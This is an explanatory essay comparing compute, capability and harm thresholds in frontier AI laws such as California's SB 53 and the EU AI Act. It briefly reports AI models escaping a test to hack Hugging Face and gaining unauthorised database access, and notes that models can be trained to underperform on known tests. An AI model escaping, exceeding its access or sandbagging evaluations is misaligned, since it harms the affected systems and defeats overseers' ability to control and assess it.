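# Do AI safety rules tied to computing power distort developers' incentives?

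## What can trigger a safety duty: computing power, capability or harm

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most legislators have chosen to use computing power to decide which companies and models are covered. A developer comes under the law once it trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which officials can count fairly easily. But they worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and the damage that could follow. Critics would therefore use tested capabilities, company size or actual harm instead. Some complain that a rule about computing power misses dangerous models, while others complain that it gives developers a reason to build differently, in ways that leave the public no safer. The second complaint,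 about incentives, needs different evidence from the first.

Both the risks and the laws have grown quickly. In the year after California passed its frontier AI law, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They list which companies to cover as one of the choices California still faces. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three rival proposals from members of Congress.

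### From inputs to harm

A developer uses inputs such as chips, electricity, data, staff and money to train a model with certain capabilities. The risk, meaning how likely harm is and how severe it would be, depends on those capabilities and on facts about the world, such as who can use the model and how well society has prepared. If the risk comes about, the result is harm.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, put compute, capability and risk in the same order. They call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, meaning something measurable that stands in for it, and training compute a very imperfect one.

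Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good example despite its age because Meta published figures that leading developers usually keep secret. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), using up to 16,000 specialised chips. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

To test for one dangerous capability, Meta asked small teams to write fictional plans for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had an AI model. Meta reported that the teams with the model had no significant advantage.

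The risk also depended on how Meta released the model. Meta let anyone download it, so a user could retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Meta could not take it back. If Meta had kept the same model on its own servers and monitored its use, the inputs and capabilities would have been the same but the risk would have been lower. Harm, the last link, would be an event. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers harm on the scale of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

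A regulator can base a safety duty on the computing power used to develop a model, the model's capabilities, or the harm that results. Computing power can be measured precisely and early, but it is only loosely related to danger. Measurements closer to harm are more relevant, but they may come too late to prevent it.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For a language model, two figures give a good estimate:

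training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 reflects how training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations. For Llama 3.1 405B the sum is:

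6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would have crossed the American threshold if Meta had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens.

The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of existing text. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to how well it did. SB 53 counts this later training too. Each token that the model writes during practice takes about 2 operations per parameter before any learning takes place, so an estimate from pretraining alone can be much too low for a recent model. Operations that a finished model performs when it answers users do not count, an omission that matters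 more than it once did. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, points out that much of the computing for newer reasoning models happens when they answer queries.

### The trigger and the duty

Laws described as "compute-based regulation" have at least two parts, which people often don't distinguish. The trigger is the fact that brings a developer or a model under a duty, and the duty is what the developer must then do. SB 53's trigger is based on an input, compute, but its main duty concerns capabilities. A large developer that meets the trigger must define dangerous capabilities, assess its models for them and publish how it does so. The law does not prescribe how much compute a developer should use.

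Either part can refer to any stage of the chain:

| Stage | Trigger: whom the rule covers | Duty: what they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | California Legislature, SB 53: developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Hashim and colleagues on the draft SAFE AI Act: keep within official limits on inputs to development |
| Capabilities | Third Way on the EU AI Act: providers of a model that officials designate for its capabilities, though its compute is below the threshold | California Legislature, SB 53: assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
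| Outcomes | California Legislature, SB 53: developers whose model is involved in a critical safety incident, which they must report | Koessler and colleagues on US aviation: keep the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour |

SB 53's duty to report incidents is triggered by outcomes, but it applies only to developers already above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The aviation rule applies before any crash, but it belongs in the outcome row because it limits the estimated risk of harm and lets the manufacturer choose the engineering. SB 53 sets no numerical limit on estimated risk.

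Company size is not part of the chain from computing power to capability to harm, because it describes the developer rather than the model. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace nevertheless proposes it as the main basis for frontier AI regulation, following American rules for banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

### What each kind of threshold is for

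In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes and cannot replace one another.

In their scheme, a compute threshold is a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look and perhaps some precautions, such as better security against theft. They say nobody should use compute to decide whether a training run or a release may go ahead, because it is such a rough guide to danger.

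A capability threshold can serve that purpose. It is based on a specific ability, such as giving working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and a developer whose model has that ability must add extra safeguards before going any further with it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer may have to pause. When the paper appeared in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies for themselves, but regulators had not yet adopted any.

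A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues regard thresholds like these as ideal in principle, but they are difficult to apply to AI because the risk is hard to measure. Nuclear engineers can draw on long experience of how valves and pumps fail, whereas estimates of AI risk remain highly unreliable.

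They therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The developer then tests against that level. For bioweapons, the calculation has to include how many people would want to use such instructions and what else would stop them. The paper finds that companies, in their own policies, mostly considered whether a capability could lead to mass harm and neglected how likely this was, which can make a threshold stricter than necessary.

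The objection that FLOP are a poor measure of danger is strong against a law that bans a model because of its FLOP. It is weaker against a law that uses FLOP to choose which models should be tested, though how much weaker depends on what the law requires for the models it selects.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of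 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first to reach it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. President Trump revoked the order, but state law still uses the threshold.

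SB 53 uses computing power to define a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers have very different duties from other frontier developers.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that lists facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report concerns. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer does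 not have to report every case in which one of its models breaks into a computer system.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers.

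These rules give developers only a modest reason to redesign a training run to stay below 10^26 operations. A start-up that crosses that threshold must publish basic facts on a web page and has a reporting duty that carries no civil penalty. A large company has a heavier burden, but it is still mostly testing, writing and disclosure under rules that the company largely drafts for itself. The penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue that puts a company in the upper tier.

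New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of the same type, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a floor of $100 million in compute costs and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and Illinois SB 315 matches that language. All three laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They differ in details such as reporting deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

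The European Commission may change its threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which it does every year. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) again set the trigger at 10^26 operations, which regulators could adjust by rule (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Duties rose with the size of the developer, and the largest would have had to hire licensed outside auditors. The bill defined incidents more broadly than California does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong,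 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm, including unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters).

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that her version and its two rivals would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they impose different duties. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican have published as a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let officials limit the inputs to development or how fast capabilities grow.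 Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

It is less clear who would fall under the last two bills. The sponsors' November announcement of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) refers to "frontier models" without giving a number. Schiff's announcement, which Targeted News Service reprinted in part, refers to "the most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Hashim and colleagues give no numerical trigger for either bill. The choice of trigger will matter more than it did in California. Having to publish a document takes some staff time, but if crossing the line means waiting for a licence while competitors sell their models, staying below it could be worth a great deal of money to a company.

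### Distortion and poor coverage

Distortion here means a change in how a developer builds that the rule causes but that does not reduce risk. For example, suppose a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but stops at 9.9 × 10^25 because of the law, then recovers the lost performance by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. The model has much the same abilities and poses much the same danger to the public, and the company may have paid more for it.

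Small changes to the story would change the conclusion. If the company stopped early because chips were too expensive, the rule did not cause the change. If it crossed the computing threshold, hired testers and fixed a weakness they found, the rule changed its conduct as legislators intended. If it settled for a weaker model that could do less damage, the risk fell. Losing the better model might still be regrettable, but that loss has to be weighed against the gain in safety.

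Economists have studied this kind of distortion in other industries for decades. The best-known case is the Averch–Johnson effect, the predicted tendency of a utility to use too much capital when its regulator lets it earn a percentage return on it.

Poor coverage is a separate problem from distorted incentives, because a trigger can catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones even if every developer behaves as it would have without the law. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. A trigger is also likely to catch harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be far behind the frontier by then.

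A compute threshold can leave a dangerous model uncovered with or without distorting the developer's choices. For example, a company might distil a model that inherits a dangerous ability from its parent but whose training compute is far below 10^26. If the company did this because small models are cheaper to run, the law fails to cover a dangerous model but hasn't changed what the company built. If the company did it to escape the law, the law has distorted its choice and fails to cover the model as a result. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what the company would have built without the law, because inspecting the model won't show why it was distilled.

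Gaps in coverage and distorted incentives also need different remedies. Legislators can improve coverage by moving the threshold or letting officials designate models below it, but developers would still have a reason to stay under the new threshold. Triggers based on capability or harm can create incentives of their own. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates of risk. The distortion would then affect a developer's estimates rather than its training run.

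## The case for training compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is a poor measure of danger. They argue that a regulator must choose which models to examine before anyone has examined them, and that compute is the best available basis for that choice. Heim and Koessler (2024) make this case most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Koessler also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds described earlier. Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI take nearly the same position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* and call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

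### Why compute

The most important property Heim and Koessler claim for compute is that it tracks a model's ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute rises. Models with smaller errors usually do better on practical tasks. A more able model can do more damage if misused, and more people will depend on it, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler accept that each step in this argument holds only roughly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, thinks the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number in law.

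Abilities can also appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Some researchers think the skill improves gradually and only seems to jump because tests mark answers as right or wrong. Either way, testers find only the dangerous abilities they think to look for. A rule based on training compute covers a very large new model before anyone knows what it can do.

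Compute is easier to measure than ability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because booking thousands of chips requires planning how long they will run. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft, before there is a finished model to test. Tests of ability come later, and a company can train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability. Pistillo and colleagues concede that companies may also find creative ways to count their compute.

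Outsiders can check how much computing a training run used without learning a company's technical secrets, provided they can see its use of chips. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 20,000 of them for six months. A company would struggle to hide a run that size. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, adds that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

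The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because no other company has billing records. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, discuss the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. Outsiders without access to records measure compute much less accurately. When Epoch AI estimated it from models' test scores, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is easily enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

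Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler put the 2024 cost of renting chips at about $70 million for 10^26 operations and about $7 million for 10^25, not counting staff or experiments. But a well-funded start-up could afford $7 million, and the computing a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. California's revenue test protects small companies more directly.

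### Examine first, then decide on safeguards

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to identify which models to examine, then basing safeguards on the results. A developer that plans a run above the threshold notifies the regulator and secures the model against theft. It then tests the model for dangerous abilities, using further training and other techniques to bring out its full abilities. If the developer finds nothing of concern, it may drop the precautions.

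The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it poses to society, although having many users does not prove that it does harm. Heim and Koessler conclude from such cases that a crude proxy should trigger only duties that are provisional and cheap to meet, while a better proxy can justify expensive and final ones. By this rule, training a model with more than 10^26 operations can justify requiring its developer to report or test it, but not banning it.

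A threshold set too high may leave a dangerous model unexamined, which is worse than making a developer test a harmless one. That is a reason to set the threshold low, but doing so conflicts with the aim of sparing small companies. Transformer argues that without any threshold, every new model would need costly tests that only the largest companies could afford. This is a good argument against testing every model, but it does not rule out another cheap filter, such as company size.

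The two-stage design also gives developers less reason to stay below the threshold. Suppose every model trained with more than 10^26 operations needed the same expensive safeguards. A company would have to pay for them even if its model were harmless, and could avoid the whole expense by training slightly less. If crossing the threshold triggers only an examination, that company saves much less by staying below it.

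This reasoning is weaker for a company that expects the examination to go badly. By staying below the threshold, it would avoid both the tests and the safeguards they would lead to. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid examination for the models that most need it. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly addresses this, because using less training compute does not guarantee that a model avoids examination.

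### Would developers train less to escape the rules?

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer would lose too much by cutting its training compute to escape the law. With a given design and training method, less compute produces a less capable model, so the company would have a worse product. That model would usually also be less dangerous to the public. Heim and Koessler also want compute to trigger only inexpensive duties. Together, these points suggest that a company would not give up valuable abilities to save a modest sum on tests and reports.

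That conclusion assumes that the developer gains more from the extra ability than it loses by complying with the duties. Those losses include the wages of the people who run tests and write reports, any delay to a release, and the chance that officials will block it. The assumption is easy to accept for California's law, which mainly requires documents. It is less certain in Europe, where the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Even if the Commission seldom uses these powers, a company planning a launch has to allow for them. A law that required a licence for every model above a compute threshold would make the assumption even harder to defend, and would break Heim and Koessler's own rule about crude proxies.

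The answer also assumes that developers have no easy way to recover the lost ability. Heim and Koessler make their claim only for fixed algorithms. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could move computing from training to inference, the work a finished model does when it answers, and get an equally capable system with less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises four ways around a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos listed: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute for each answer. Where these methods work well, the developer loses little ability and the danger remains. *Beyond Training* finds no law that imposes a duty based on inference compute, but it still considers training thresholds useful for picking out models early.

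If the duties are light because the examination is undemanding, developers have little reason to avoid it, but the public also gains little from it.

### The growing number of models above a fixed threshold

Developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assume that the total compute used for AI grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed forecast, and 6.3, from past data on training. The lower figure gets three times the weight. They then assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

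Next they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90 percent went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest. They run the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecast of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

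| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The yearly additions grow as well. Going by the medians, 17 models pass 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual model counts all fell within its ranges. This support is limited because they based their assumptions on data that included those years, and some of the ranges are wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the method's range was 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54.

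Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, fits the forecast for the European threshold. It has 33 models at or above 10^25, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Another 22 might be above the threshold. Only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have an estimate above 10^26, compared with the seven forecast by the end of 2025, but several recent models have no estimate. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision.

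Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the source of the earlier projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027. It projects 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. Kumar and Manning's figure of 24 is well inside that range. Better data should come from the European Commission, which must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 52* page.

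Some of the models in these forecasts will never be sold in Europe, but companies that modify someone else's model could add to the number the law covers. The workload could still be heavy. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the Act covered all 77 models forecast for the end of the year, there would be about two per staff member.

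Defenders reply that officials can update the threshold. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. Every three months, a regulator would cover the new models that meet it. In their median forecast, the number of new models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

But it is not obvious that the threshold should go up. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold. To keep covering the same ability, officials would have to lower the threshold, and the number of covered models would grow even faster. Raising it would leave out new models as capable as the ones that first worried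 officials.

Heim and Koessler would raise or lower the threshold depending on what examiners learn. It can rise if models of a certain size prove harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them. This is sensible, but it requires officials to act on what they learn, and so far they have not changed the thresholds.

### What would count against this view

Heim and Koessler wrote that compute would become less useful as a filter if scaling laws stopped holding or if pretraining came to matter less for a model's final capabilities. They expected any such change to be gradual, and they doubted that improvements made after pretraining could make a model as capable as one pretrained on many times more compute. They would be wrong if general-purpose models far below the threshold regularly matched the dangerous capabilities of models above it. A single dangerous biology model would not prove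 them wrong, because they and Pistillo and colleagues already accept that compute thresholds can miss specialised models.

Their claim that compute is hard to avoid would fail if companies stopped training just below a threshold and still sold products as capable as those of rivals above it. Their defence that the duties are light would then be weaker than they suppose, since even a small saving can be worthwhile if staying below the threshold barely reduces performance.

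The two-stage design also needs examinations that can tell dangerous models from harmless ones. In 2024 Heim and Koessler warned that regulators might lack the expertise to check tests of models' abilities, and that there was no mature group of outside testers to do it. If that is still true when the European threshold covers more than a hundred models, regulators will be using compute to select models for examinations that nobody can carry out properly.

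## The case for triggers based on dangerous capabilities

If legislators fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the most direct rule would cover any model that can do so, however little computing its developer used. Supporters of capability-based triggers argue that such a rule would cover the right models and encourage developers to make them less dangerous, since doing so could reduce the developers' duties. The Center for Data Innovation adds that a compute threshold can be unfair because two models with identical capabilities may face different rules.

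### Where compute and danger part

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether models become riskier at a particular amount of compute, and concluded that the thresholds then in use would probably fail. Hooker ran the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), sets out her main arguments.

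The primer compares compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds that doctors use. Doctors have good evidence of how low birth weight relates to later harm. A compute threshold depends on two looser links, from more compute to more capability and from more capability to more risk.

The link between compute and capability is loose because developers have other ways to improve a model. They can remove duplicates and poor material from its training data, train it on a stronger model's answers, or connect it to outside tools. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But the laws count operations, not parameters, and the gap in operations is smaller. Falcon's developers reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP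 for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, a factor of about five rather than 22. Llama also came out seven months later, when methods had improved. The comparison is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is a poor way to rank models released at the same time. It also concerns general tests rather than dangerous abilities.

Reasoning models have strengthened the critics' case. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* examines reasoning training, the extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, this probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. At the time, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four- to fivefold a year. SB 53 adds the two kinds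 together. If an operation spent on reasoning training adds more ability than one spent on pretraining, two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

The relationship between a model's capabilities and its risk depends on the data it learned from, its safety training and who uses it. President Biden's 2023 order partly accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models that learn from biological sequence data such as genomes.

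### The veto of SB 1047 and the California report

Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety testing, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), opponents complained that it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them.

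In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Only the first objection supports a capability-based trigger. The second supports rules about use, since a model has the same abilities in a hospital as in a video game. The bill would have let a state agency update the compute threshold, but changing the threshold would not have met either objection.

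Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). It describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advises legislators to decide what a policy is for before they choose a threshold. One that works for disclosure might therefore not work for outside assessment. The report also advises legislators to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. LawAI's comments on an earlier version, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), agree and list distillation and more efficient algorithms among the developments that could make a compute figure obsolete. This advice could favour capability tests, but Bommasani and colleagues also note that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science.

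Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, although it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the bill he had vetoed and still leaves out small, specialised models. The main change was that the duties became much lighter.

A 2026 hack exposed a different weakness in California's SB 53, which defines critical incidents narrowly. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A capability-based trigger would not have closed this gap, because OpenAI was already a covered developer. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Within weeks, Newsom had revived the shutdown requirement from the bill he vetoed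 (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

### Building a capability-based trigger

Legislators start by naming a harm, such as an attack with a known disease that kills more than 50 people. They then define the capability that would make that harm more likely. The definition has to describe help that makes a difference, because "knowledge of biology" would cover every good model. The capability might be guiding someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience through steps they would otherwise get wrong.

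Next they choose tests. A set of exam questions is cheap and can rule out weak models. A trial with human teams, like Meta's, takes longer but measures how much the model helps them.

Then they set a level. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt such an attack and that 1 percent of them would succeed without AI, for an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. If legislators will accept no more than 0.3, the duty should begin with a model that raises the success rate to 1.5 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, though. If there were 60 attempts a year, the average would be 0.6 even without AI, already twice the limit. Officials or companies therefore have to choose the level largely by judgement.

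Finally, the law attaches a duty to that level, such as checking customers' identities or protecting the model's weights against theft.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a threshold of this kind for AI research. It would be crossed if AI sped up AI research enough to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kaplan (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid" this happening without human oversight.

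No test can show whether a company has reached that level. Its staff would have to compare their actual pace of progress with the pace they would have managed without AI, which nobody can observe. They would also have to distinguish AI's contribution from the effect of having more chips and more people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

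*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an investor filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading and the earlier judgment concerns a single model. If a statute used this threshold, the difference could decide whether a duty had begun, so legislators would have to specify whether the trigger applies to a model or to a company, and whether a forecast is enough.

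They would also have to choose what duty the trigger imposes. In November 2026, California officials suggested giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 already gives companies' own thresholds some legal force, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. But the company sets the thresholds and can revise them.

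### The European definition

The EU AI Act's legal test is capability, although people often describe it as a compute-based law. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Compute serves only as evidence. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but this presumption can be rebutted. The Commission can also designate models below that figure, based on factors such as test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users.

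This definition compares a model with its rivals and does not refer to any particular danger. A model that was among the best in 2024 might no longer meet it in 2027, although it could help an attacker just as much. A mediocre model with one outstanding and dangerous skill might never meet it. The definition also gives developers an odd incentive, because a company could avoid meeting it by staying behind the leaders, but it is much less clear that the company could do so by removing a dangerous skill from a leading model.

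The Center for Data Innovation praises the definition for moving with the frontier. It also wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write an American definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. These aims can conflict, because moving with the frontier keeps the number of covered models small by dropping older ones, which a definition based on danger would have to keep covering until society can cope with what they do.

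### How developers could lighten their duties

A developer whose model has passed 10^26 operations gains little under SB 53 by making it safer, because the law requires much the same documents for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. The only way to avoid them is to train with less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, argues that companies will do this to avoid scrutiny. It adds that start-ups, universities and most Chinese companies already have a reason to economise because they have less compute. They would do so without any law, so the law distorts only the choices of companies that cut compute to avoid scrutiny.

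A capability-based trigger also lets a developer avoid added duties by making its model less dangerous. Suppose a developer must maintain safeguards costing $15 million a year if its model is skilled at growing dangerous viruses. The developer could leave the relevant papers out of the training data. If few customers pay for that skill, the developer has good reason to do so, and the risk falls with little loss to anyone.

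Many dangerous abilities are worth far more. A model that finds software flaws helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them. If this ability earns $40 million a year, the developer will keep it and pay the $15 million. The public still benefits, provided the safeguards work. But if the developer must instead wait six months for a licence and lose $60 million in sales, it does better to remove the ability. Attackers then lose a tool, and so do the people who defend hospitals and banks. Whether the public is safer depends on which side would have benefited more from it, and the developer's calculation doesn't include that.

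AI research is an extreme case, because a company that trained its models to be worse at it would slow its own progress. Hardly any duty short of a ban would lead a company to do that. A trigger like Anthropic's can lead to oversight while giving the company little reason to build a less capable model.

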